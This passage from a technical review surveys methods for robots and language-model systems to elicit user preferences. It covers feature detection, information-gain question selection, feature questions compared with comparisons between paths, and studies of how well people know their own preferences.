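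The researchers compared the method with two robots that asked at random. One picked a new feature for every extra demonstration, and the other picked a feature at the start and kept it. They also included an oracle, which always had access to what the user had neglected.

With four features, when the neglected one was uprightness, the laptop or the person, the method learned faster than the random robots, finished with a higher score and came close to the oracle. When it was table height, the robot had little left to learn. Paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low, so the score was high before the robot asked anything. The variance test measures doubt about a feature, not how much a mistake would matter, so the robot may ask about a feature it was already handling well. In the October follow-up, a robot that wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature started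 out behind the oracle because it discarded what it had correctly learned about that feature.

The method kept its advantage for all six pairs of neglected features, though the gain varied in size. When the four irrelevant features were added and GPT-5.2 filtered the list, the method matched or beat the random robots in every condition. But the random robots had no filter and could waste requests on the apple or the fork, so some of the advantage must come from the filter, and the trials don't show how much. A robot that chose at random from the filtered list would have made a fairer comparison.

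The simulated user also suits the method in several ways. Its behavior follows the same formula that the robot uses to interpret it, and it either attends to a feature or ignores it entirely, whereas a real person might attend a little. Its preferences depend on the four features that a typical person would care about, so the trials never tested the filter on an unusual preference. But the simulated user ignored all the other features when responding to a request, and real people would probably give more informative demonstrations. A study with 12 people and a real arm did not test the detection step, because the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature.

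### Asking when the model can't explain a change in behaviour

The variance test needs several demonstrations and a feature that the robot can already measure. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, start from a pair of demonstrations in which the user behaved differently for no stated reason. In their example, the user wants a mobile robot to throw away a can. The user steers the robot straight to the bin when a shirt is on the floor, but steers it around a drill in the same place. The instruction is the same both times, so it doesn't explain the detour.

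The robot searches for pairs like this, where the paths differ substantially but the instruction alone gives the same list of relevant features. It tells GPT-4 what the two scenes have in common, how they differ, and that the user took different paths. GPT-4 suggests preferences that could explain the change and gives each a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 1. If the chosen preference is to avoid electronics, the robot adds it to the prompt and has GPT-4 filter the features again. In a trial with a real robot, this let it avoid a laptop, although the demonstrations had only shown it avoiding a drill.

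The robot decides whether to ask by calculating the entropy of GPT-4's scores. For example, with three candidate preferences, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, and scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.57 bits. Peng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0, so in the first case the robot would adopt the leading candidate, and in the second it would ask the user to describe the preference in their own words.

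The researchers first tested the method without questions, on nine simulated tasks involving preferences that many people share, such as picking a ripe tomato or avoiding a hot stove. It generally did better than a filter based on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four tasks. They then tested it on personal preferences, such as a favourite food, where general knowledge helps little. GPT-4's scores had higher entropy on these tasks, as they should. However, the researchers chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing this difference, so they had no separate test of whether it was a good choice.

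In a study with 12 people, a robot that learned from participants' own descriptions of their preferences succeeded more often than one that relied on GPT-4's guesses. The participants also found it much less frustrating to describe a preference than to pick the relevant features from a list. But the study had everyone describe their preferences, whether or not GPT-4 was unsure, so it is good evidence that the answers help but little evidence of whether the robot would ask at the right times.

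GPT-4's input also includes only which objects were present, not how the user moved, so it can infer that the user avoids electronics but not how much room to leave around them. A more serious problem is that the robot decides whether to ask based on GPT-4's own estimate of its confidence. If GPT-4 gives a score of 0.9 to the wrong preference, the entropy is low and the robot carries on without asking. The variance test is less prone to this error because it measures what the user did, though it also relies on a language model to filter the list.

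### Resolving a vague instruction without asking

Masked IRL, the method of Hwang and colleagues, never asks the user anything. GPT-5 uses the demonstration to turn a vague command such as "stay away" into one or two complete ones. GPT-4o then looks at the 19 numbers that describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person, and marks the ones that matter for the command. The researchers call this set of marks a mask. Its accuracy depends on how clear the instruction was:

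| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then rewritten using the demonstration | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Rewriting the command removed many irrelevant numbers from the mask but made it miss slightly more of the relevant ones. A clear instruction did better on both measures. The gap between the last two rows roughly shows how much a successful clarifying question could help.

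As with the GPT-5.2 filter, the results depend on whether the system treats the model's marks as final. Hwang and colleagues tried deleting every unmarked number, which worked poorly with GPT-4o's imperfect masks. Their preferred version keeps all the numbers. During training, it adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalises the reward function if the score changes, so the robot learns to disregard those numbers unless the demonstrations provide good evidence that they matter. This version worked much better with GPT-4o's imperfect masks. A comparison system that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

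A question would be most useful at the rewriting step. In 23.6% of cases, none of GPT-5's suggested commands was correct. It suggested only 1.12 commands on average, so it offered more than one in at most 12% of cases. So in at least about half of the failures, GPT-5 gave one wrong command and no alternative that would have signaled doubt. The researchers also trained the reward functions on the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, which makes the later results look somewhat better than a typical round would. They suggest adding an explicit estimate of uncertainty to the mask, which a robot could also use to decide when to ask.

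Masked IRL requires no extra effort from the user, so it suits tasks where the demonstration shows what the user meant and mistakes do little harm. But if the user's path avoids the laptop and the person equally, the demonstration can't show which one "stay away" referred to.

### Drawing up features through a dialogue between models

Listing the features of a coffee cup on a table is fairly easy. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) consider tasks where this is much harder, such as choosing lockdown rules in a pandemic or giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Trial runs in these settings would be slow or dangerous, so their system has to produce a reward function without them.

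It begins with a structured dialogue between two instances of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder (someone with an interest in the outcome) and the other a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they collect objectives that people might have, discard any that the available data can't measure, and write a Python function for each remaining one. In the pandemic task, the dialogue might reduce the 312 numbers in the data to the share of the population in critical condition, the severity of current restrictions and hospital capacity. The number of features isn't fixed in advance. The models also estimate the range of values each feature could take.

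The system then learns the weights from choices between pairs of imagined outcomes. One might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. The system generates these outcomes by picking values from the estimated ranges. Each pair differs in at most two features, which the researchers expect to make the comparison easier.

To find out how much the dialogue contributed, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the same procedure on the raw data. They measured how closely the learned reward function agreed with the true one when ranking 500 test runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In the insulin task, which had two different true reward functions, agreement was 0.74 and 0.71 with features from the dialogue, compared with 0.44 and 0.07 with the raw data. The program picks comparisons whose answers are uncertain, and with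 the raw data it kept picking ones where the options differed in irrelevant numbers.

No real stakeholder takes part in the dialogue, although a person can describe the objectives at the start. The features are therefore the ones that Gemini predicts people will want, and an objective such as public trust is left out if nothing in the data measures it. In the experiments, formulas and language models also made all the choices between outcomes. People could check the list of features before anyone compares outcomes, as they did with GPT-4's lists in the earlier robot experiments, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

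## Choosing the question that tells the most

Once a system has a list of features and some evidence about which are in doubt, it has to decide what to ask first. GATE leaves that decision to the language model, prompting it only to ask something informative. A system can instead calculate how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty and ask the one that would reduce it most. Statisticians developed this approach, called Bayesian experimental design, for choosing scientific experiments, and the same mathematics applies to choosing questions for a user.

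### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Suppose a user cares about exactly one of the coffee robot's four features. The robot gives the laptop a probability of 1/2, the person 1/4, and the cup's angle and height 1/8 each. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the robot is overall:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Here that comes to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If the robot asked a truthful user about one feature at a time, starting with the most probable, it would also need 1.75 questions on average, because it would need one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise.

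The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy from asking it. If the robot asks whether the laptop matters, a yes removes all uncertainty. A no leaves the other three features with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. Both answers are equally likely, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.75 bits and the information gain is 1 bit. Asking about height has an information gain of only 0.54 bits, because seven times out of eight the answer is no, which leaves 1.38 bits of uncertainty.

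| Question about | Chance that the feature matters | Gain if answers are truthful | Gain if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Person | 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Cup's angle | 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Height | 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Occasional mistakes are surprisingly costly. When one answer in ten is wrong, a yes about the laptop raises its probability only to 90%, and the question loses almost half its value. A second formula gives the same results and shows where the loss comes from:

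information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the user's true preference)

The robot assigns equal probability to a yes and a no about the laptop, so the first term is 1 bit. Even given the user's true preference, the robot couldn't predict the answer with certainty, because of the 10% error rate. Subtracting the 0.47 bits of uncertainty from that noise leaves a gain of 0.53 bits.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the second term with a film recommender that asks about ice cream. Nobody can predict which flavour a stranger will name, so the first term is high. But the answer is just as unpredictable for someone who loves westerns as for someone who hates them, so the second term is equally high and the gain is zero. A system that picked the question with the least predictable answer could easily ask about ice cream. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information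 Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the measure to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley, who built on Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of entropy.

### A language model for the wording, a Bayesian model for the choice

To calculate information gain, a system needs a set of possible preferences and the probability of each answer given each preference. Handa and colleagues get both from a conventional Bayesian model and use GPT-4 for everything that involves language.

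GPT-4 lists ten topics for news articles and ranks them by how likely they are to interest people. The Bayesian model gives each topic a weight, which is initially as likely to be negative as positive. The higher GPT-4 ranks a topic, the more widely its weight can vary. The tenth topic starts with at most a tenth of the spread of the first, so under the model's initial assumptions it probably matters little. This saves questions if GPT-4's ranking is roughly right, but a reader who loves the lowest-ranked topic starts at a disadvantage.

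The exact posterior would be too hard to compute, so the model keeps a sample of possible users, called personas, each with a complete set of ten weights. In every question, the user chooses between two kinds of article, each defined by two of the ten topics. That allows 990 questions, few enough for the program to score them all.

The score depends on how the personas would answer. Suppose half of them would choose the first kind of article with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Both answers are equally likely overall, but each persona is fairly predictable, so the question gains 0.53 bits. If every persona would choose the first kind with probability 0.5, the overall split is the same, but the gain is zero because the answer can't be used to tell the personas apart.

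GPT-4 turns the winning pair into a question and invents an example article for each option. After the user answers, the model gives more weight to the personas that predicted the answer and draws a new sample based on them. GPT-4 then rates two real articles on the ten topics, and the Bayesian model uses the ratings to predict which one the user would prefer.

The researchers tested different combinations of question and prediction:

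| What chooses the question | What the user sees | What makes the predictions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Two kinds of article | Bayesian model | 44 |
| Bayesian model | Two kinds of article | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | Two kinds of article | Bayesian model | 48 |
| GPT-4 | Two kinds of article | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4 | An open question | GPT-4 | 39 |
| Bayesian model | Lists of feature values | Bayesian model | 39 |

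The first and third rows give the fairest test of the calculation, because they differ only in how the question is chosen. The Bayesian model's questions improved predictions more than the questions GPT-4 chose when prompted to be informative. The score was the area under the curve of accuracy gains over time, much as in GATE. The paper plots these areas without printing their values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. One participant complained that GPT-4 should have been comparing the options they had already chosen, which suggests a reason for the difference, since such comparisons help a system learn which of two liked topics matters more.

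The wording mattered too. In the last row, participants saw the calculated comparison as lists of feature values, with a key explaining each value. The predictions were much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". Participants rated the methods about equally mentally demanding.

The researchers also asked people to rank the ten topics, but these rankings predicted choices less well than the weights the model had learned. Someone may sincerely rank politics above food and still choose most food articles over most political ones, so asking people to rank features is a poor substitute for asking them to make trade-offs.

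The method covered only one domain and a fixed list of topics, and it could ask only questions with two options. The Bayesian model could not use free-text answers, so it could not benefit from open questions. Other researchers have kept the calculation but let the language model write its own questions.

### Scoring questions that a language model writes

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested this in an online shop. Each of their 150 tasks had ten products of the same type, such as phone cases, and a simulated customer who wanted one of them. GPT-4 wrote eight yes-or-no questions based on the product descriptions and the conversation so far, and judged which products fit each answer. The program started with equal probabilities for all ten products and asked the question that would leave the lowest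 expected entropy, or uncertainty about which product the customer wanted. If each product clearly fits only one answer, the best possible first question splits the products five and five.

The researchers compared this method with two ways of prompting GPT-4 for a single question. In one, GPT-4 acted as a seller. In the other, called ReAct, it first reasoned about what to ask. All three methods picked the final product the same way. Choosing questions by calculation gave better results after three questions than either prompting method did after four. If GPT-4 wrote only one candidate question, the first method would be identical to the seller prompt, so most of the gain probably comes from having eight to choose from.

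These tests were easier than real shopping because GPT-4 also played the customer, and the customer always wanted something on the list. Each answer either fit a product or ruled it out, so one mistaken answer could permanently eliminate the right product.

A robot tidying a fridge has no such list of options. In *APRICOT*, Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024) generate one from two demonstrations of how the user puts groceries away. A language model proposes five preferences in ordinary words, all consistent with both demonstrations. For example, the user might want all fruit on the top shelf, or only the large fruit. The model writes two yes-or-no questions for each pair of preferences, 20 in total. It then answers each question as a user with each preference would, and the system calculates the question's information gain from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

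APRICOT also has a more practical rule for when to stop asking. For each candidate preference, the robot plans where to put the groceries it has to put away now. It stops once one of these plans is good enough on average, even if several preferences are still possible. Suppose two candidates remain, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A plan that is perfect under the first but puts half the groceries in the wrong place under the second has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The robot stops asking because this is below the paper's threshold of 0.07. Entropy alone would not justify stopping there, since it doesn't measure whether the remaining uncertainty affects what the robot does.

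The results below, from 100 simulated cases, compare the method with versions in which the language model ran the interview itself. The question counts for those versions are calculated from the percentage savings in the paper.

| Method | Correct preference | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35% | 0 |
| Language model runs the whole interview | 39% | about 7.7 |
| Language model runs the interview with a list of candidates | 43% | about 4 |
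| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

The third version also had a list of candidates, so its lower score must come from how it chose questions, interpreted answers or decided to stop. In one example, it misinterpreted a "no" and settled on the wrong candidate. APRICOT still failed in 42% of cases, and it has no way to find the true preference if that preference isn't equivalent to any of the five candidates. A language model simulated the users here too.

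Choudhury and colleagues' BED-LLM generates a new list of hypotheses as the conversation goes on. For film recommendations, each hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's tastes. The language model writes a varied set of these descriptions. The program discards any that conflict with the answers so far and gives the rest equal probability. The model then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how a user matching each description would answer. BED-LLM asks the question with the highest information gain and repeats the process.

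In a test with 200 simulated film fans, each system asked five questions and recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from prompting alone, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing games described below. As the ice cream example would suggest, choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than prompting alone.

### When the probabilities are wrong

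These methods all take some of their probabilities from a language model, and language models are often overconfident. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o kept suggesting hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, increasingly so as conversations got longer. They measured the effect using the game 20 Questions, in which one model tries to identify something by asking another model yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o succeeded with 100 targets of each kind.

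| How the question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting, with reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM's candidate questions, with GPT-4o choosing | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM using only the unpredictability of the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
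| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Without the check for contradictions, the calculation did worse than simple prompting on animals and things. A calculation based on bad probabilities can therefore be worse than none. But when the probabilities were reasonable, the calculation helped. GPT-4o did 22 to 36 percentage points worse when it had to pick the most informative candidate question by judgement instead. Across all six models tested, full BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of prompting alone.

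With this check, the program may throw out the correct hypothesis if a user gives a wrong answer. Choudhury and colleagues discard a hypothesis only if it makes one of the user's answers very unlikely. The right cut-off depends on how often people make mistakes, but the experiments included no human users.

The model that asks the questions can also get better probabilities from another model. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, found that BED-LLM helped only modestly with a small Gemma 4 model, probably because the model was poor at estimating the answers. They had GPT-5 estimate the answers instead, for a fixed list of 200 animals, and trained the small model to ask questions with high information gain according to those estimates. The trained model won more games than BED-LLM in most subjects. It no longer had to calculate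 information gain during the game, so an average game took 39 seconds, compared with almost 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

The list still has to cover what users might want. When Kriz and colleagues trained the model on 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, its success rate on animals in general fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. In training, "Is it a mammal?" had a gain of zero because the answer was always yes, so training didn't teach the model to ask one of the best opening questions.

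It is unclear how far such training carries over to new tasks. Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a medical guessing game, then had it question simulated patients in specialties it had not practised on. GPT-5 diagnosed the patients from the transcripts with 90.2% accuracy, up from 84.8% before the questioning model was trained, but with 92 cases that difference could be due to chance. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), which trained a language model to imitate a Bayesian questioner, found no transfer to a task left out of training.

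Outside preference elicitation, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) had systems choose which biology experiment to run next. It used one trained model to estimate each hypothesis's probability and another to simulate results. Using these models to choose experiments by expected information gain yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, although the leading methods tied on one dataset.

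### Informative questions that people can't answer

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) uses a language model to turn a driver's instructions into weights on ten features of a route, such as time, safety and scenery. The system then refines the weights by asking the driver to compare pairs of routes. A comparison that is useful in theory may be impossible for the driver to judge.

With good initial weights, the system needs to ask fewer questions. In a second test, with a simulated household robot, it predicted 92% of preferences correctly after five comparisons, compared with 82% for a method that learned from comparisons alone. But the result depended on the language model, and GPT-4o-mini misinterpreted some instructions so badly that the robot's plans were worse than they would have been without the instructions.

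MAPLE chooses a comparison by ranking pairs of routes on an uncertainty score, which is the average probability, over the possible weights, that the driver would pick the route that suits them less. This score is highest when the two routes are almost equally good, which is also when people find it hardest to choose. The simulated driver could answer about 64% of all comparisons but only 43% of those that MAPLE ranked highest.

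Mahmud and colleagues therefore added a filter. Drivers can say why a comparison was difficult, and a language model uses their remarks to choose the highest-ranked pair they should be able to compare. This raised the share of answerable comparisons from 43% to 58%, and the learned weights predicted the driver's choices better. The filter helps only if the language model does better than guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 72% of the answerable comparisons and 62% of the unanswerable ones. Mistral 7B recognised 65% and 30%, so it would have made the selection worse. With the household robot, Gemini's filter produced only two or three more answers in 30 attempts and improved accuracy slightly. The study had no human participants, and its simulated user followed a simple rule about which comparisons were too close to answer.

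The uncertainty score is part of the problem. Information gain would already rank close comparisons lower, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts nearly random answers to them. But it doesn't account for difficulties the formula leaves out, such as unfamiliar terms or too many features to watch at once. Merker and colleagues addressed the problem of too many features in their October 2026 follow-up. Their coffee robot chose pairs of movements by information gain, starting from a prior that reflected what the demonstrations had missed. It also told people which feature to concentrate on. The 12 participants found these comparisons easier and less demanding than ones without an explanation, and the robot learned their assigned preferences more accurately.

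### Looking more than one question ahead

All the methods above choose the best next question, which may not be the best first question in a series. Suppose an assistant in a camera shop asks whether a customer understands technical terms. The answer may reveal nothing about which camera the customer wants, in which case the question has zero information gain. But the answer does help the assistant judge whether the customer could reliably answer a question about aperture.

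Kriz and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. One test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which eight of the other tests are useful for this patient. They trained one small model to maximise the information from the next test, and another to maximise the total from the next two. The second model learned to start with the test that shows which others are useful. It was slightly behind after one test, but after five it could identify the disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the first model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

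Ordinary questions leave less room for planning. In simulated games about animals, Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest several questions and estimated what each would lead to. After two questions, an average of 28.0 possible animals remained when the first question was chosen for its immediate gain, compared with 25.8 when both questions were planned for. The two methods led to different choices most often in the opening turns and usually led to the same choice by the eighth.

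Training models to look ahead produced similarly small gains. In games about everyday objects, a model trained to look three questions ahead could predict 32.7% of the hidden object's properties after five turns, compared with 29.7% for a model trained on one-step gain. The difference had disappeared by turn 20. Most users would stop well before then, so they might get some of the early benefit, but three percentage points is a small improvement for the extra training.

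## Asking about a feature or showing concrete cases

A robot that is unsure about the laptop can ask a feature question, such as "Does distance to the laptop matter?" It can also show the user two paths that differ mainly in that distance and ask which is better. The information-gain calculation can score either kind of question. The two answers give the robot different information. The user has to be able to describe a preference to answer the feature question, but only has to recognise the better path to choose between the two.

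### What each answer reveals

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for distance to the laptop (0, 1 and 4) and already has the correct weight for distance to the person, which is 2. The user answers feature questions truthfully and chooses between paths according to the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.

| Laptop weight | At the start | After "yes, it matters" | After a choice of the path farther from the laptop |
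|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 44% |

The two paths in the last column are 0.7 and 0.2 from the laptop and otherwise identical. A user who doesn't care about the laptop would still pick the farther path half the time, so picking it is only weak evidence that the user cares about the laptop. The feature question has an information gain of 0.92 bits, compared with only 0.09 for the choice between paths. Even with a very consistent user (β = 5), the choice would gain only 0.24 bits.

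However, the user's yes leaves laptop weights of 1 and 4 equally likely, and the difference affects what the robot should do when it can't stay far from both the laptop and the person. The robot can show the user one path far from the laptop (0.7) and close to the person (0.2), and another with the distances reversed. The user picks the first path with probability 0.38 if the laptop's weight is 1, and 0.73 if it is 4. If the user picks it, the probability of a weight of 4 rises from 50% to 66%. The robot could instead ask which distance matters more, but Handa and colleagues found with news topics that such rankings are a weaker guide than actual trade-offs.

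This example favours the feature question by leaving out negative weights. If weights could be negative, a yes wouldn't show whether the user wants more or less of the feature, whereas a choice between paths would give some evidence. The example also favours showing paths, because the first pair differs in only one respect. A real path that stays further from the laptop may also be longer, higher or closer to something else. Any of these differences could explain the user's choice, and the robot may not measure the one that does.

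### Which questions people ask and like to answer

People learning a new task mostly ask feature questions. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles in a certain order. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked before and while trying the task themselves. The researchers distinguished three types:

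- A label query presents an action and asks whether it is correct.
- A demonstration query asks the teacher to show what to do, often from a particular starting position.
- A feature query asks about an aspect of the task in general terms, such as whether it matters how one holds a block.

Participants asked an average of about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. Participants asked directly whether a feature mattered in only 28% of the feature queries. In another 35%, they asked whether a feature had to have a certain value, such as whether the top circle had to be green, and in 27% they asked whether it could have a certain value.

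Participants handled objects or gestured during 59% of their feature queries. One person held a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can likewise name a feature and show examples of it in the same question, which helps with features that are hard to describe, such as the angle of a wrist.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. The robot then asked two scripted questions about each skill.

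| | Label query | Demonstration query | Feature query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | "Can I pour at different heights?" |
| Time to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |
| People who found it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who found it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |

The differences in smartness were statistically significant, but those in ease were not. People answered label queries quickly, but first they had to watch the robot carry out the whole movement. Including the asking, label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds. A few participants had trouble understanding the feature queries, which added to the time those took. Each type of query was also paired with only one skill, so the skills may account for some of the differences.

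Most participants answered with a plain yes or no, even when that left something out. One approved a way of pouring cereal and later wrote that it would only work with a full box. Some didn't mention such conditions to the robot because they doubted it would understand. A language model could use a condition like "only if the box is full", provided users know they can say it.

### Whether people know what drives their choices

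A feature question is only useful if people know what matters to them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gave a famous reason to doubt that they do. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, almost all denied that it had affected them.

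People also reported influences that had made no detectable difference. In another of the studies, students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions described the baby's messy crib. Readers found the extract equally moving with or without this description, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by picking a cause that seems plausible, much as an outside observer would. If so, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The distance between a cup of coffee and a laptop is both, so the theory gives little reason to distrust a person's answer about it. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of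 position to avoid looking silly.

The stocking study also shows a risk of learning from choices alone. A system given only the shoppers' choices might conclude that they wanted stockings from the right-hand side of the table. Although the shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, they would have been right to say that they didn't care about position. A robot that always displayed the longer path on the right could similarly mistake the effect of position for a preference for longer paths.

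*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues instead that the study concerned the causes of a decision rather than the process of deciding, and so does not show that introspection is unreliable. This distinction matters less for a robot, which can use any answer that predicts what the user wants, whether it comes from introspection or from reasoning about past behaviour.

More recent measurements are fairly encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose between options with several attributes and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants correctly identified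 the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

In a student thesis about food choices, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. The 471 participants ranked nine attributes of food, and only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices implied mattered most to them. Random guessing would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, or three for every attribute, so the top attribute inferred from their choices may often have been wrong too. A person can also be wrong about which attribute comes first and still have a good idea of which ones matter. Asking people whether a noticeable feature matters therefore seems safer than asking exactly how much it matters.

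### Asking for a choice and a reason

A system can also ask for both. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred, then which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(user names feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|)

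In the earlier coffee robot example, path A was 0.5 farther from the laptop than path B and 0.2 closer to the person. The user's laptop weight was either 2 or 0, and choosing A raised the robot's probability for a weight of 2 from 50% to 62%. If the weight is 2, the laptop contributes 1.0 to the difference between the paths and the person contributes 0.4, so with β = 1 the user would name the laptop with probability 0.44. If the weight is 0, that probability is 0.22. If the user chooses A and names the laptop, the probability that the weight is 2 rises to 76%.

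Ten students tested the method by answering 20 questions that asked only for a choice and 20 that also asked for a reason. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations and preferred the one learned from choices and reasons 74% of the time. The comparison is fair in that both styles were learned from the same number of pairs of paths, but giving reasons took extra effort that the students could have used to judge more pairs.

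In a pilot study, people also chose more consistently when they had to give a reason. Basu and colleagues estimated β, which measures this consistency, at 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. They suggest that the pairs may have been easier to compare, since their method favours paths that differ in only a few features. In simulations, when several features contributed about equally, letting users answer "I don't know" worked better than making them name one.

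*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns from the features people don't mention when they explain a preference. Suppose a forager prefers a green, round, light mushroom to a red, flat, heavy one. Colour, shape or weight could explain this. If the forager says that colour and shape made the difference, the method infers that weight didn't. It then adds a training pair in which the mushrooms have swapped weights, and assumes that the forager would still prefer the green one. With six features, an answer that mentions only one can produce up to 31 extra pairs, because any combination of the other five can be swapped.

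These extra pairs are reliable only if people mention everything that matters. A user of the coffee robot might prefer a path that is farther from both the laptop (0.7 against 0.2) and the person (0.8 against 0.2), but mention only the laptop because the person seems too obvious to mention. The robot then swaps the two paths' distances to the person and assumes that the user would still choose the path farther from the laptop. If both features have a weight of 2, the path farther from the laptop now scores 1.8 and the other 2.0, so the robot learns from a wrong example. Peng and colleagues reduce the risk by swapping only values that appeared in the original pair, which avoids assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters, but this would not have prevented the error here.

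The full method also asks which mushroom is better on each feature separately. In simulations, it needed fewer examples than learning from choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where real people wrote descriptions, such as a wish for few stops, and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

The researchers then tested three kinds of question with 36 people, 12 for each kind. Again the full method learned the most accurate rewards. But the researchers had assigned the participants their preferences, with explicit scores for each feature. Participants could look up the reason for a choice, which is much easier than working out the reasons behind their own preferences.

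The results on effort are harder to interpret. People who compared the mushrooms feature by feature took longer than those who only chose between them, and found the task more frustrating. People who compared them feature by feature and also described what mattered showed no significant increase in time or frustration. This is surprising because they had more to do. With 12 people in each group, the result may reflect differences between the people in them.

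### Naming the feature before a demonstration

Merker and colleagues' coffee robot names a feature it is uncertain about and asks for a new demonstration that focuses on it. Their May 2026 study compared this method with two alternatives. Twelve people each tried all three while guiding a real robot arm carrying a mug. In the alternative with no guidance, the robot only asked them to show it how to move the mug. In the other, it first moved along the path it currently rated best.

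Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The doubtful feature was the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. The researchers combined these demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward function improved. The first column of results uses a scale on which the full range of possible rewards is 1.

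| What the robot did before the demonstration | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the doubtful feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant. The differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant.

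The improvement depended on weighting the demonstrations so that the robot relied on the new ones for the named feature and the old ones for the rest. When the researchers removed this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature therefore helped largely by justifying this weighting, since without guidance a participant could have been concentrating on any of the four features.

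Participants responded to the robot's request. When it named the distance to the person, for example, the distance to the laptop varied more than three times as much between participants as it did without guidance, which suggests that they paid less attention to that distance. When participants instead watched the robot's current path, they often misidentified what it needed to learn, though some preferred this condition because it gave them a specific movement to correct.

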